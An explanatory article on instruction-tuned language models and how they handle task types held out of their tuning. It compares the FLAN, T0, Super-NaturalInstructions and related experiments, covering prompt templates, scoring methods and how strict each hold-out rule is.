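# How instruction-tuned language models handle task types held out of their training

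## Instruction tuning and the test on unseen tasks

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and it writes by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. Instruction tuning is a further stage of training in which developers collect examples of many tasks, such as translation, summarisation or sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable, put a plain-language description of the task before each example, and train the model on the result. Three research efforts made the method prominent in 2021 and 2022: FLAN at Google, T0 in the open BigScience project, and Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of tasks from 88 contributors. Each team kept certain kinds of task out of the tuning data, tested the tuned model on them, and reported that it could often perform them. This result has several possible explanations, and telling them apart requires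 looking carefully at what the tuning data contained and in what sense the test tasks were new.

### What tuning adds to a base model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any instruction tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced FLAN, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from a base model called LaMDA-PT. It has 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 2.49 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, dialogues and Wikipedia. When the researchers gave it the sentence "The dog runs." and asked it to translate the sentence into French, LaMDA-PT continued with "The dog runs after the cat". This is a reasonable prediction of text, since a sentence about a dog is often followed by more about the dog.

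People who want answers from a base model tend to write the question as a document whose next words would be the answer. For natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the usual prompt for OpenAI's GPT-3 consisted of the first sentence, the word "question", the second sentence, the words "true, false, or neither?" and finally "answer:". The most likely next word is then one of the three labels. The FLAN prompt for the same item labels one sentence as the premise and the other as the hypothesis, and includes a direct question about whether the first entails the second, much like a question one would ask a person.

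Instruction tuning trains the model to respond to direct requests of this kind. One training example has the instruction "Please translate this sentence to French", the input "The dog runs." and the target output "Le chien court." The model receives the instruction and input as a single text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the target output a more probable continuation. The training data mixes examples like this from dozens or hundreds of datasets. The model is still trained to predict text, as the base model was, but the text it must predict is now the target output. Instruction tuning is also short compared with pretraining, the original training on raw text. FLAN's tuning took fewer than 2% as many training steps as its pretraining.

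The teams turned existing datasets into instructions with prompt templates, which are fixed wordings with slots for the parts that vary. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021), the T0 paper, describes a prompt as a pair of such templates, one for the input and one for the target. One of its input templates for NLI reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and the matching target template converts the dataset's numerical label into "yes" for entailment, "maybe" for neither and "no" for contradiction. If the premise is "all the shops are shut" and the hypothesis is "the bakery is open", the target is "no". A computer can apply the templates to every item in the dataset, so nobody has to write each instruction by hand.

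A dataset normally has several templates. Wei and colleagues wrote ten for each dataset, so that the model would not become tied to one phrasing, and picked one at random for every example. Up to three of the ten could reverse the task, for instance by asking for a film review with a given sentiment when the dataset was built for classifying the sentiment of reviews. The T0 team collected its templates through an open call, and some are fairly inventive. One presents the comparison of two questions as the problem of a website administrator deciding whether to merge two posts.

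### The notation

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, give the set-up a compact form. Each task t has an instruction I_t and a set of instances, which are pairs of an input x and an output y. A model M receives the instruction and an input and should return the output:

M(I_t, x) = y

In the example above, I_t is the request for a French translation, x is "The dog runs." and y is "Le chien court." If I_t asked for the past tense instead, the correct y for the same x would be "The dog ran." A task is unseen if none of its instances were used to train M, so the instruction is the only source of information about the task at test time. Some instructions give much more information than others. In Super-NaturalInstructions, task definitions average 56.6 words, and most tasks also come with examples of correct and incorrect outputs, each with a short explanation.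 FLAN's instructions average 8.2 words.

The equation specifies what the model should return but not how the model produces it. M's parameters hold information from pretraining and from tuning on other tasks, so "the only source of information" describes only what the researchers supply at the test. A model might also return the right y while making little use of I_t. For example, if the input consists of two sentences and a list of answers such as "yes", "no" and "maybe", its form alone reveals a good deal about the task.

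### Three kinds of novelty

Almost any test of a language model involves something new, and the word "unseen" covers three quite different situations.

Suppose developers tune a model to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, then test it on IMDB reviews they had set aside. The model faces new instances of a trained task. This is the ordinary test in machine learning, and success shows that the model has done more than memorize answers.

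If the test reviews come instead from Yelp, where people write about restaurants and shops, the model is tested on a new dataset of a task type it was trained on. A task type is a group of tasks that ask for the same kind of judgement or output. The subject matter and vocabulary have changed, but the task is still to decide whether the writer was pleased.

Handling a new task type is a larger step. For example, developers might tune a model on sentiment analysis, translation and summarisation, leave out every natural language inference (NLI) dataset, and then test the model on NLI as a held-out task type. Wei and colleagues adopted this stricter standard because some earlier work had called a task unseen as long as the same dataset did not appear in training. Under their rule, a dataset counts as unseen only if tuning included nothing from any task group it belongs to.

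The papers use the word "task" differently, which makes them easy to misread. Webson and colleagues use it to mean a general ability that a group of datasets tests, so their "held-out task" is a held-out task type in the sense above. Wang and colleagues define tasks much more narrowly. They count 1,616, and a single dataset can yield several. For example, the NLI dataset MultiNLI supplies four of their test tasks. They sort the tasks into 76 types, and their test tasks belong to types that were held out of training.

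### The task types that recur

Six task types come up again and again in this research.

| Task type | What the model has to decide | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Whether one sentence follows from another | Does "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet"? | No |
| Paraphrase identification | Whether two sentences mean the same | "How do I learn to swim?" and "What is the best way to learn swimming?" | Yes |
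| Coreference resolution | To whom or what an expression refers | Katrina gave Christine a stuffed animal, but she already had this one. Who is "she"? | Christine |
| Sentence completion | Which option best continues a text | Caroline never drinks soda. Her friends dare her to, and she wants to win. Does she refuse it or drink it? | She drinks it |
| Word sense disambiguation | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | "Bank" in "They fished from the bank" and "The bank raised its fees" | No |
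| Question answering | The answer to a question | Which season is it in the Northern Hemisphere when it tilts toward the Sun? | Summer |

The items for NLI and coreference resolution are based on test tasks in Wang and colleagues' paper, and those for sentence completion and question answering are based on items in Wei and colleagues' paper. The other two are invented examples. Question answering is a broad label. The model may have a passage that contains the answer, a list of options, or only what it learned in pretraining, which is called closed-book question answering. Researchers disagree about where some of the boundaries between task types lie, such as the one between paraphrase identification and NLI.

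### Prompts and scores

In a zero-shot test the prompt contains the instruction and the input, with no worked examples. In a few-shot test the prompt also contains a handful of solved cases of the same task. Wei and colleagues write the few-shot prompt for k solved cases as

instruct(x_1) ⊕ y_1 ⊕ … ⊕ instruct(x_k) ⊕ y_k ⊕ instruct(x)

where instruct(x) is the input wrapped in its instruction and ⊕ joins two pieces of text with a separator between them. They use at most sixteen solved cases. The solved cases sit only in the prompt and the model's parameters stay as they were, so a task type can be held out of tuning and still have a few-shot test. Zero-shot describes the prompt, whereas "held out" describes the tuning data.

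The distinction between zero-shot and few-shot prompts matters because solved examples reveal much that the instruction may have left vague, above all the output space, the set of answers the task allows. A correct answer after several solved examples is therefore weaker evidence that the model used the instruction. Wang and colleagues' standard prompt contains a task definition and two correct examples, so it is few-shot even though the task is new. T0's tests and FLAN's main tests are zero-shot.

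Scoring raises a separate difficulty, since a model can produce any text at all and the scorer has to decide what counts as right. For tasks with a short list of possible answers, one solution is rank classification. The model does not write anything. The researchers compute, for each listed answer c, the probability that the model gives to c as the continuation of the prompt, and take the most probable one as the model's answer:

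answer = the c with the highest log p(c | I_t, x)

A prediction is correct if it matches the label, and accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Guessing scores about 50% with two options and 33% with three. Because the method considers only the listed options, it can get an answer even from a base model that would ramble if it wrote freely. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the model would have answered in the required form on its own.

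Wei and colleagues also point out a subtler flaw in rank classification, which is that a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying the same thing. Suppose it gives 0.30 to "no", 0.20 to "yes", 0.15 to "certainly" and 0.10 to "it does". The affirmative answers add up to 0.45, yet rank classification returns "no". Their remedy is to append the list of permitted answers to the prompt, which shows the model which wordings are wanted but also reveals the output space. Answer length can distort the ranking too. Webson and colleagues do not correct for it, and since each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one, long options tend to start at a disadvantage. This hardly matters for "yes" and "no", but it may matter when the options are whole sentences.

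Wang and colleagues instead let the model write its answer and compare the text with a reference. For their overall results they use ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap between two texts that Chin-Yew Lin devised in 2004 to evaluate summaries. It is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The precision P is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the model's output, and the recall R is its length divided by the length of the reference. The usual score is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). If the reference is "detailed observation of stars" and the model writes "observation of distant stars", the shared sequence is "observation of stars", which is three of the four words in each text. The score is then 0.75, or 75 on the scale of 0 to 100 that papers generally use.

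ROUGE-L can score translation, title writing and one-word classification with a single measure, but this makes the scoring somewhat less precise. If the reference is "she did not leave", the output "she did leave" scores about 86 although it states the opposite. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can score highly on grammar correction by copying the input, which is mostly correct already. A ROUGE-L score of 60 is therefore not equivalent to an accuracy of 60%, and results from tests that use different measures cannot be compared directly.

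### The question and three candidate answers

Wei and colleagues tuned their model hoping it would learn to follow instructions in general, including those for tasks left out of the tuning. Webson and colleagues describe a similar idea as the leading hypothesis about why prompts work, but say they are agnostic about it. They also suspect that pretraining explains much of why prompts work, since the web contains, for example, many pages of trivia questions with answers, which are in effect training data for closed-book question answering. This leaves open what produces the right output when an instruction-tuned model is given a task type that its tuning did not include.

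One account, template retrieval, holds that the model handles the new task by applying a procedure it learned for a similar training task, for instance by treating NLI as a variant of paraphrase identification. A second account, ability selection, holds that tuning adds no new ability and only makes the model use one it already had from pretraining. A third, pursuit of the stated aim, holds that the instruction's criterion for success determines the output, even where the familiar response to such an input would be wrong.

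## What the FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions experiments found

All three accounts try to explain why instruction-tuned models do better on held-out task types than the base models they started from. Most of the early evidence for this improvement comes from three experiments, which differ in the model, the training data, the scoring and how the researchers prompted the base model for comparison. This prompting considerably affects the size of the reported gains.

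### FLAN

Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by task type. They tuned the base model, LaMDA-PT, on all but one cluster and tested it on the one left out, then repeated this for each cluster, starting again from the base model. FLAN is therefore a family of models. The one tested on NLI, for example, had translation in its tuning data. They tuned each model on at most 30,000 examples from any dataset, and tuning took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips.

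The most informative comparison is between FLAN and LaMDA-PT, the model it was tuned from. Because LaMDA-PT handles plain requests badly, the researchers gave it the prompts OpenAI wrote for GPT-3. The scores below are zero-shot accuracies in per cent, and FLAN's are averages over up to ten templates.

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Chance | LaMDA-PT | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | NLI with two answers | 50 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
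| ANLI, round 3 | NLI with three answers | 33.3 | 39.3 | 47.0 |
| OpenBookQA | Choose the answer to a science question | 25 | 41.8 | 77.4 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no from a passage | 50 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| ARC, challenge set | Choose the answer to a school science question | 25 | 42.0 | 61.7 |
| SST-2 | Judge the sentiment of a film review | 50 | 51.0 | 92.6 |
| StoryCloze | Choose the ending of a short story | 50 | 79.5 | 92.2 |
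| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 50 | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| Winogrande | Work out what a word refers to | 50 | 68.3 | 67.3 |

FLAN's gains over zero-shot LaMDA-PT range from more than 40 points on SST-2 to nothing on BoolQ, where LaMDA-PT was already good. Some of the largest gains shrink once the base model gets a few solved examples in its prompt. Five examples raised LaMDA-PT's score on SST-2 from 51.0 to 92.3, about the same as FLAN's zero-shot score. Similarly, on English-to-French translation, LaMDA-PT scored 11.2 zero-shot and 31.5 with five examples, while FLAN scored 32.9 zero-shot. These are BLEU scores, which measure how far a translation shares short word sequences with a reference. In these cases the base model could already do the task but needed something to show it which task was wanted. On the first round of ANLI, tuning raised the score but examples in the prompt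 did not. LaMDA-PT scored 39.6 zero-shot and 39.0 with five examples, while FLAN scored 47.7.

The paper's most commonly quoted result is that FLAN beat the larger, 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 was tested zero-shot, and on ten when it was tested few-shot. These counts use the best template for each dataset, which the researchers chose by checking all of them on a development set, a batch of labelled examples kept for such choices. The choice of template can matter a lot. On CB, a small NLI dataset, FLAN averaged 64.1 over its templates and scored 83.9 with the best one, although the validation set has only 56 items, so each is worth almost two points. Choosing templates this way also uses a few labelled examples of the held-out task. GPT-3 probably had a similar advantage, because its prompts had also gone through some manual selection, so the comparison is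 not obviously unfair. But it is less informative than the comparison with LaMDA-PT, because GPT-3 differs from FLAN in size and pretraining data as well as in its lack of tuning.

FLAN did worst on commonsense reasoning and coreference resolution, beating its base model on only three of seven such datasets. Wei and colleagues think this is because many of these tasks ask the model to finish a sentence or paragraph, which it learned to do in pretraining, so an instruction adds almost nothing. This explanation seems right for COPA, where the base model already scored 90, and for Winogrande. It fits StoryCloze less well, because choosing a story's ending also means continuing a text, yet FLAN gained almost thirteen points there.

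#### More clusters, more datasets, larger models

The researchers held out NLI, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning together and tuned models on one to seven of the remaining clusters, adding those with the most datasets first. Average performance on the held-out types rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. Because the clusters were added in a fixed order, the results don't show which cluster helped which held-out type. The researchers also kept all seven clusters and varied the number of datasets in each. Going from one dataset per cluster to four improved the average by almost 10%. To their surprise, going from one template per dataset to ten made hardly any difference.

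The FLAN researchers also repeated the tuning on versions of the base model with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models' performance on held-out task types but worsened that of the other three. The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that a small model uses up its capacity learning the forty or so training tasks, whereas a large one has room left to learn to follow instructions as well. Taken at face value, the result would mean that only very large models can generalise to new task types.

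The last experiment tested whether instruction tuning also helps when the model is given no worded instruction. It used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's parameters fixed and trains a short sequence of numerical vectors, here ten, placed before the input. The tests covered the eight tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark, using FLAN models that had not been tuned on any task from the same cluster. With just 32 labelled examples to train the vectors, FLAN scored 83.0 on RTE and LaMDA-PT scored 52.4. With the full training sets, the gap on RTE narrowed to 91.7 against 82.0. FLAN was ahead on all eight tasks in both settings, so instruction tuning also made the model easier to steer towards such tasks without instructions in English.

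### T0

Webson and colleagues built T0 from a version of T5, another Google model that is much smaller and has a different design, with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. T5 learned by filling gaps in a trillion tokens of web text, which left it poor at continuing a text. The team therefore used T5+LM, an 11-billion-parameter version that other researchers had trained on a further 100 billion tokens of ordinary next-word prediction.

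The T0 team tuned one model and held out four task types at once: NLI, coreference resolution, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation. The tuning mixture contained 39 datasets with about eight prompts each, and the test covered eleven datasets from the four held-out types. The base model and T0 received the same prompts. For each dataset, the team reported the median score over all prompts, because choosing the best prompt would have leaked information from the test task.

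The table gives median accuracies for nine of the eleven datasets. It includes a smaller T0 built from the 3-billion-parameter version of the same base model.

| Dataset | Task type | Chance | Base model, 11B | T0, 3B | T0, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | NLI | 50 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 |
| CB | NLI | 33.3 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| ANLI, round 1 | NLI | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 | NLI | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
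| ANLI, round 3 | NLI | 33.3 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 42.4 |
| COPA | Sentence completion | 50 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 |
| StoryCloze | Sentence completion | 50 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Winogrande | Coreference resolution | 50 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
| WiC | Word sense disambiguation | 50 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 |

The base model is at or near chance on every row, and the 11-billion-parameter T0 is above it on every row. The gains are very uneven, however. Because chance differs between the datasets, a fairer comparison is the share of the distance from chance to a perfect score that the model covers:

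(accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

By this measure, T0 covers 89% of the distance on StoryCloze, 82% on COPA and 62% on RTE, but only 21% on Winogrande, 14% on WiC and 9% on the second round of ANLI. Three of the four held-out task types have at least one poor result among these figures. Results vary even within NLI, where T0 does well on RTE and CB but poorly on ANLI.

Part of the explanation is that ANLI is hard, because its writers looked for items that existing models got wrong. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, scored only 43.5 on the third round after supervised training, roughly the same as T0 without any. Difficulty doesn't explain T0's weak result on WiC in the same way. T0++, a variant that the T0 team tuned on datasets including WiC, had a median score of 70.0 on it. A model of this size could evidently learn the task from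 examples, but tuning on other tasks plus an instruction got it only seven points above guessing.

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of the eleven datasets despite being about sixteen times smaller. The exceptions were Winogrande and HellaSwag, a sentence-completion set on which the form of the prompt matters a lot. GPT-3's developers had reported one prompt per dataset, so Webson and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE with the same ten prompts they had used for T0. One of these was the published GPT-3 prompt, which scored 58.8, below the published 63.5. The other nine had a median of 53.0, about as good as guessing.

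This check also helps explain why tuning raised accuracy on RTE by only 5 points for FLAN but 29 for T0, although the two ended close together, at 78.3 and 81.2. The difference in gains comes almost entirely from the base models' starting scores. LaMDA-PT is larger than T5+LM, which probably helped, but it also had prompts in the style that suits a base model, whereas T5+LM had to answer questions phrased for an instruction-tuned one. GPT-3 fell to chance when it had to do the same. A large part of T0's measured gain on RTE may therefore be a gain in responding to a certain kind of prompt. We can't tell how large from these numbers, because neither team ran T5+LM with prompts designed for it.

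#### More prompts and more data

With one prompt per dataset in tuning, the 11-billion-parameter model already reached a median of 79.2 on RTE, 87.5 on COPA and 93.0 on StoryCloze, so most of the improvement on these three does not depend on varied wording. CB benefited from more prompts, with its median rising from 50.9 with one prompt per dataset to 78.6 with the full set. Moving from one prompt per tuning dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median on eight of the eleven test datasets, and adding prompts that reverse a task raised it on nine. The T0 team therefore thinks that varied prompts help, whereas FLAN's ten templates had a negligible effect.

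Tuning on more datasets raised T0's median scores on held-out NLI datasets, but not always steadily. The T0 paper compares T0, which was tuned on 39 datasets, with T0+ (49 datasets) and T0++ (55) on the five NLI datasets held out from all three. According to the main text, the median rose on all five at both steps. But in the full results in the appendix, the RTE median falls from 81.2 to 65.0 at the first step and then rises to 84.8 at the second, and the CB median goes from 78.6 to 71.4 to 83.9. All five medians are still higher at 55 datasets than at 39.

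The same team ran T0 on fourteen tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that many researchers assembled to test unusual skills. T0 scored higher than its base model on nearly all of them, but the gains again varied widely. Accuracy rose from 31.0 to 55.4 on working out the order of a set of objects, and from 38.3 to 64.7 on Vitamin C, a task of checking claims against evidence. It rose only from 50.0 to 51.8 on syllogisms, and from 51.6 to 52.5 on telling true statements from common misconceptions.

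### Why small models gained in one experiment and lost in the other

FLAN's method made an 8-billion-parameter model worse on held-out task types. Webson and colleagues report that their method improved a 3-billion-parameter model, and they name two differences that might explain why the results differ.

One difference between T0 and FLAN is the base model. T0 builds on T5, which was pretrained by filling gaps in text and has an encoder that reads the whole input before the decoder writes anything. FLAN builds on LaMDA-PT, which reads from left to right and was pretrained only to predict the next token. The T0 team points to earlier work in which gap-filling was a much more effective form of pretraining. If that holds here, a T5 model would have learned more from pretraining than a left-to-right model of equal size. The other difference is the prompts, which are longer and more inventive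 in T0. Greater variety might force a small model to attend to the content of the instruction, whereas a model tuned on short, similar templates can succeed by recognising them. The team left both ideas to later work.

The untuned baselines may also have differed, which weakens the comparison in a way that neither idea addresses. The 11-billion-parameter T5+LM scored at chance on most of the test datasets, and a 3-billion-parameter version presumably did no better, so tuning had very little room to lower the small T0's scores. If the smaller LaMDA-PT models received GPT-3-style prompts, as the large one did in the main tests, they may have started well above chance, where tuning could lower their scores. The held-out task types also differed, since FLAN's size experiment covered closed-book question answering and T0's test did not. The improvement at 3 billion parameters is also partial.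 As the table above shows, the small T0 does well on StoryCloze and moderately on RTE and COPA, but it is indistinguishable from guessing on ANLI, Winogrande and WiC.

Later results mostly contradict the idea that instruction tuning helps only large models. In the Super-NaturalInstructions experiments, a tuned T5 model with well under a billion parameters scored far above an untuned 11-billion-parameter T5 on unseen tasks, although the prompts contained solved examples. Google's follow-up to FLAN, described below, found gains in a left-to-right model with 8 billion parameters, the size at which tuning had lowered the original FLAN's scores. The small FLAN models therefore probably did poorly because of their tuning mixture or the way they were compared.

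### Super-NaturalInstructions

Wang and colleagues ran the experiment with many more tasks, 1,616 in all. They reserved 154 tasks from twelve hand-picked task types for testing. Of these test tasks, 119 are in English and 35 involve other languages. They excluded from training every task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English experiment. To keep testing manageable, they sampled at most 100 items from each test task.

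Super-NaturalInstructions tuned T5 on its training tasks to produce Tk-Instruct. Every system compared received the same prompt, with a task definition and two solved examples, and answered in free-form text. The scores are ROUGE-L on the 119 English test tasks.

| System | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | none | 14.2 |
| Copy the output of a solved example | none | 28.5 |
| T5-LM, the base model | 11 billion | 30.2 |
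| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 tuned on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

The two copying rows show the scores of shortcuts, which the researchers measured to see how much of a score could come without solving the task. Returning the output of a randomly chosen example scores 28.5, because the answers in the classification tasks are evenly balanced and a copied label is right about as often as a guess. The base model's 30.2 is thus hardly better than the score of a method that doesn't understand the task. The bottom row is an estimate of the ceiling, from a T5 model that the researchers tuned on up to 1,000 labelled examples of each test task, kept separate from the test items. Tk-Instruct, which was tuned on other tasks, scored 31.8 points above the base model, or 72% of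 the 44.1-point gap between the base model and that ceiling.

InstructGPT is GPT-3 after further training on written requests and on people's judgements of which answers were better. Tk-Instruct beat it by 9.9 ROUGE-L points with a sixteenth of the parameters. The comparison somewhat favours Tk-Instruct, because its tuning data has the same format and the same kind of contributor as the test data. It may also favour InstructGPT, because OpenAI did not release its training data, which could include some of the test tasks. Because ROUGE-L is a crude measure, the team also asked crowdworkers to compare the systems' answers with the references. They judged Tk-Instruct's answer at least as good as the reference for 77% of the test items, and their ranking of the systems matched the ROUGE-L ranking almost exactly.

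In its multilingual track, Super-NaturalInstructions tuned a 13-billion-parameter multilingual T5 on 1,271 tasks and tested it on the 35 non-English tasks. The tuned model scored 66.1, while GPT-3 scored 51.3 and InstructGPT 52.8, both only slightly above the 50.3 obtained by copying the output of an example. The estimated ceiling was 94.0, so the tuned model closed a smaller share of the gap between copying and the ceiling than in English.

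#### T0's low score

T0 scored only 32.3 on the English tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, two points above its base model and four above the copying baseline. In its own tests, T0 with the same number of parameters had risen from chance to 81 on RTE and 95 on StoryCloze. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is prompt style, since T0 was tuned on short templates without solved examples. Their own models were similarly sensitive. One that they tuned on prompts with a single example and no definition dropped from 43.9 to 22.1 when given only a definition.

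The scoring also changed, from rank classification to written answers. A model that ranks "entailment" highest among three listed labels may write "yes" instead, which earns no credit if the reference is "entailment". The team did not test how much each of these changes contributed, but T0's ability to handle held-out task types did not carry over to instructions of a different form. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of its earlier results, that tuning had taught it to follow instructions in general.

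#### Many tasks, few examples of each

The researchers then varied the training data, using a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. As they added training tasks, the score on unseen tasks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks:

score(n) ≈ a + b · log₂ n

Here n is the number of training tasks and b is the number of points that each doubling adds. The model scored 48.4 with 128 tasks and 54.3 with all 757, which makes b about 2.3. Under this formula the score keeps rising, but each additional point takes more new tasks than the last. Raising the score from 54.3 to the ceiling of 74.3 would take nearly nine more doublings, or about 300,000 tasks. This is a rough extrapolation from two measurements, and the trend may well change before then.

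The number of examples per task mattered much less. The score stopped improving at 64 examples per task, or fewer than 50,000 across all 757 tasks. In ordinary supervised learning more examples nearly always help, and FLAN's training data included up to 30,000 per dataset. Beyond a small number, more examples of a training task improve the model's performance on that task but help little with others.

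Both results agree with FLAN's finding that more datasets per cluster help, and a good explanation of instruction tuning has to account for them. If tuning teaches the model reusable procedures, training on a wider range of tasks makes it more likely that one of those procedures fits a new task. If tuning only brings out abilities the model already has, it makes sense that a few dozen examples of each task are enough. The scaling curves alone do not show which explanation is right.

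Larger models also did better. The team tuned five sizes of T5, and performance rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Tuning did not hurt the smaller models, as it had in FLAN. Adding tasks and adding parameters can partly substitute for each other. T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters, scored 48.0 after tuning on 757 tasks, almost the same as the 3-billion-parameter model after 128. In this range, using six times as many tasks raised the score about as much as using four times as many parameters.

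### A thousand tasks and more

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ZeroPrompt*, made a much stronger claim about using more training tasks to make up for a smaller model. Working at the Chinese company Recurrent AI, they combined 80 public Chinese datasets with more than 1,000 tasks from the company's products, for 1,110 in total, and used 824 for training. They tuned models with 0.4, 1.5 and 12 billion parameters on increasing numbers of the company's tasks. With 100 training tasks, the smallest model scored 70.5 and the largest 84.8. With 800, the scores were 87.3 and 89.4, narrowing the gap from 14 points to 2. The researchers concluded that, with enough tasks, a model thirty times smaller does nearly as well using a thirtieth of the computation.

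Wang and colleagues dispute the *ZeroPrompt* claim, which they quote as saying that model size has "little impact" once the number of tasks is extremely large. In their own experiments with 757 tasks, larger models brought steady gains. A published version of *ZeroPrompt* uses the softer phrase "less impact", which its numbers support. The benchmarks differ in two respects, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to.

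In the main experiment by Xu and colleagues, the test tasks are close to the training tasks. The researchers took tasks from a company's products, such as recognising whether someone in a conversation has promised a refund, and sorted them into six types. They put some tasks of each type in the training set and some in the test set, so the company's test tasks are new datasets of familiar types, not held-out task types. In a further test, they kept two of the six types out of training and found that adding training tasks still helped. On the public datasets, which are less like the company's tasks, the average score did not rise steadily with the number of company tasks used in training. The researchers list this among their limitations and restrict their conclusion to cases where training and test tasks are somewhat alike.

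The second is that the scores had little room left to rise. A T5 model with supervised training scores around 90 on many of the company's tasks, and 97 or more on a few. Since the smallest model scores 87 and the best possible score is not far above 90, the largest can hardly be far ahead. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on individual tasks support this. It scored 99.2 on a company task about heating supply, slightly more than the supervised model, but 46.2 on a public Chinese NLI dataset with three answers, where the supervised model scored 58.2. Size may matter little for tasks like the heating one and a good deal for tasks like NLI.

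One comparison in the work supports the other experiments without any such complication. The researchers trained models on either 80 tasks with 1,280 examples each or 800 tasks with 128 examples each, keeping the total number of examples equal. Training on 800 tasks gave higher scores at every model size, by 4.8 points for the smallest model, 3.0 for the middle one and 0.7 for the largest.

In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google applied the FLAN method on a larger scale. They merged the FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions collections and added examples with written-out reasoning, for a total of 1,836 tasks. They tuned T5 models and PaLM, a left-to-right model with up to 540 billion parameters, and called the results Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. The largest Flan-PaLM beat its base model by an average of 9.4 points on several benchmarks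 held out of tuning. Most of the benefit from adding tasks came from the first 282, which fits a logarithmic curve. The same year, a team at Meta built OPT-IML by tuning models of 30 and 175 billion parameters on about 2,000 tasks. Both projects produced stronger models, but at least Google's is a weaker test than the first FLAN of how models handle new task types, because its held-out benchmarks include multiple-choice exam questions and its tuning data contained many multiple-choice questions from other sources.

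### Training data without task boundaries

All of these collections consist of datasets, each with a name, a task and an assigned task type, so researchers can hold out a whole type. Much of the InstructGPT data instead consists of requests typed by people, including OpenAI customers, and a single request can combine several task types. For example, someone might paste in an email and ask for a shorter, friendlier version with a subject line, which involves summarisation, rewriting and title writing. When Wang and colleagues compared the existing collections, they listed InstructGPT with 14,378 instructions and ten very broad types, but gave no number of tasks.

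Developers of chat assistants have largely followed this pattern, mixing human requests with requests that other models wrote. Holding out a task type from such a model takes more than dropping a cluster from a list. A researcher would need access to all the data, a way to find every request that involves the task, including those where it is only one step, and the means to tune the model again without them.

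## What makes a task type unseen

A model may still practise a task type that was dropped from its tuning data, even when every dataset is clearly labelled, because task types overlap. A dataset that stays in may require the same judgement under another name. The three teams handled this overlap differently, so "held out" means something slightly different in each paper.

### Three hold-out rules

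In a few cases, Wei and colleagues held out the most closely related clusters as well as the one they were testing. When they tested FLAN on NLI, they also removed the paraphrase cluster (MRPC, QQP and PAWS) from training, and when they tested on paraphrase, they removed NLI. When they tested on a small cluster that mixes reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning, they removed the separate clusters for those two task types. They also removed the mixed cluster when testing on either type alone.

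T0 has only one set of held-out task types, and similar types mostly stayed in the tuning data. T0 held out sentence completion partly because it might be too similar to NLI, but kept the same three paraphrase datasets in the tuning mixture. It also grouped question answering datasets by format instead of by the skill they require. As a result, T0 was trained on Cosmos QA, a multiple-choice dataset about passages that requires common sense, and tested on StoryCloze, a dataset of story endings. FLAN's rule would have removed Cosmos QA from the tuning data, because Cosmos QA belongs to FLAN's mixed cluster and StoryCloze to its commonsense reasoning cluster.

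Wang and colleagues picked the twelve test types in Super-NaturalInstructions by hand. These types include word-level, sentence-level and document-level tasks, with both short labels and written answers. The researchers also barred training tasks that shared a source dataset with a test task, which probably excluded many. Of the collection's 1,040 tasks that are entirely in English, 119 are test tasks and 757 were used for training. If the English experiment drew only on these 1,040 tasks, the source rule removed about 160.

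FLAN did not require its task clusters to use different sources, and some share them. QNLI, in the NLI cluster, reuses the questions and passages of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. WNLI, also in the NLI cluster, and WSC273, a coreference test, both come from the Winograd schema challenge, a set of sentences with a pronoun that is hard to resolve. FLAN got no obvious benefit from this overlap. It scored 59.6 on QNLI, where guessing gives 50, and 80.8 on WSC273, where its base model scored 81.0.

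### One sentence pair under each rule

A dataset builder can turn the sentences "The museum closed for good in March" and "The museum is no longer open" into an NLI item, a paraphrase item or, with a small change to the second sentence, a yes/no question about a passage. The table shows which of these forms could have appeared in each model's tuning data before its test on NLI.

| Phrasing | Question | Answer | FLAN | T0 | Tk-Instruct |
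|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paraphrase | Do the two sentences mean the same? | No | No | Yes | Depends on type and source |
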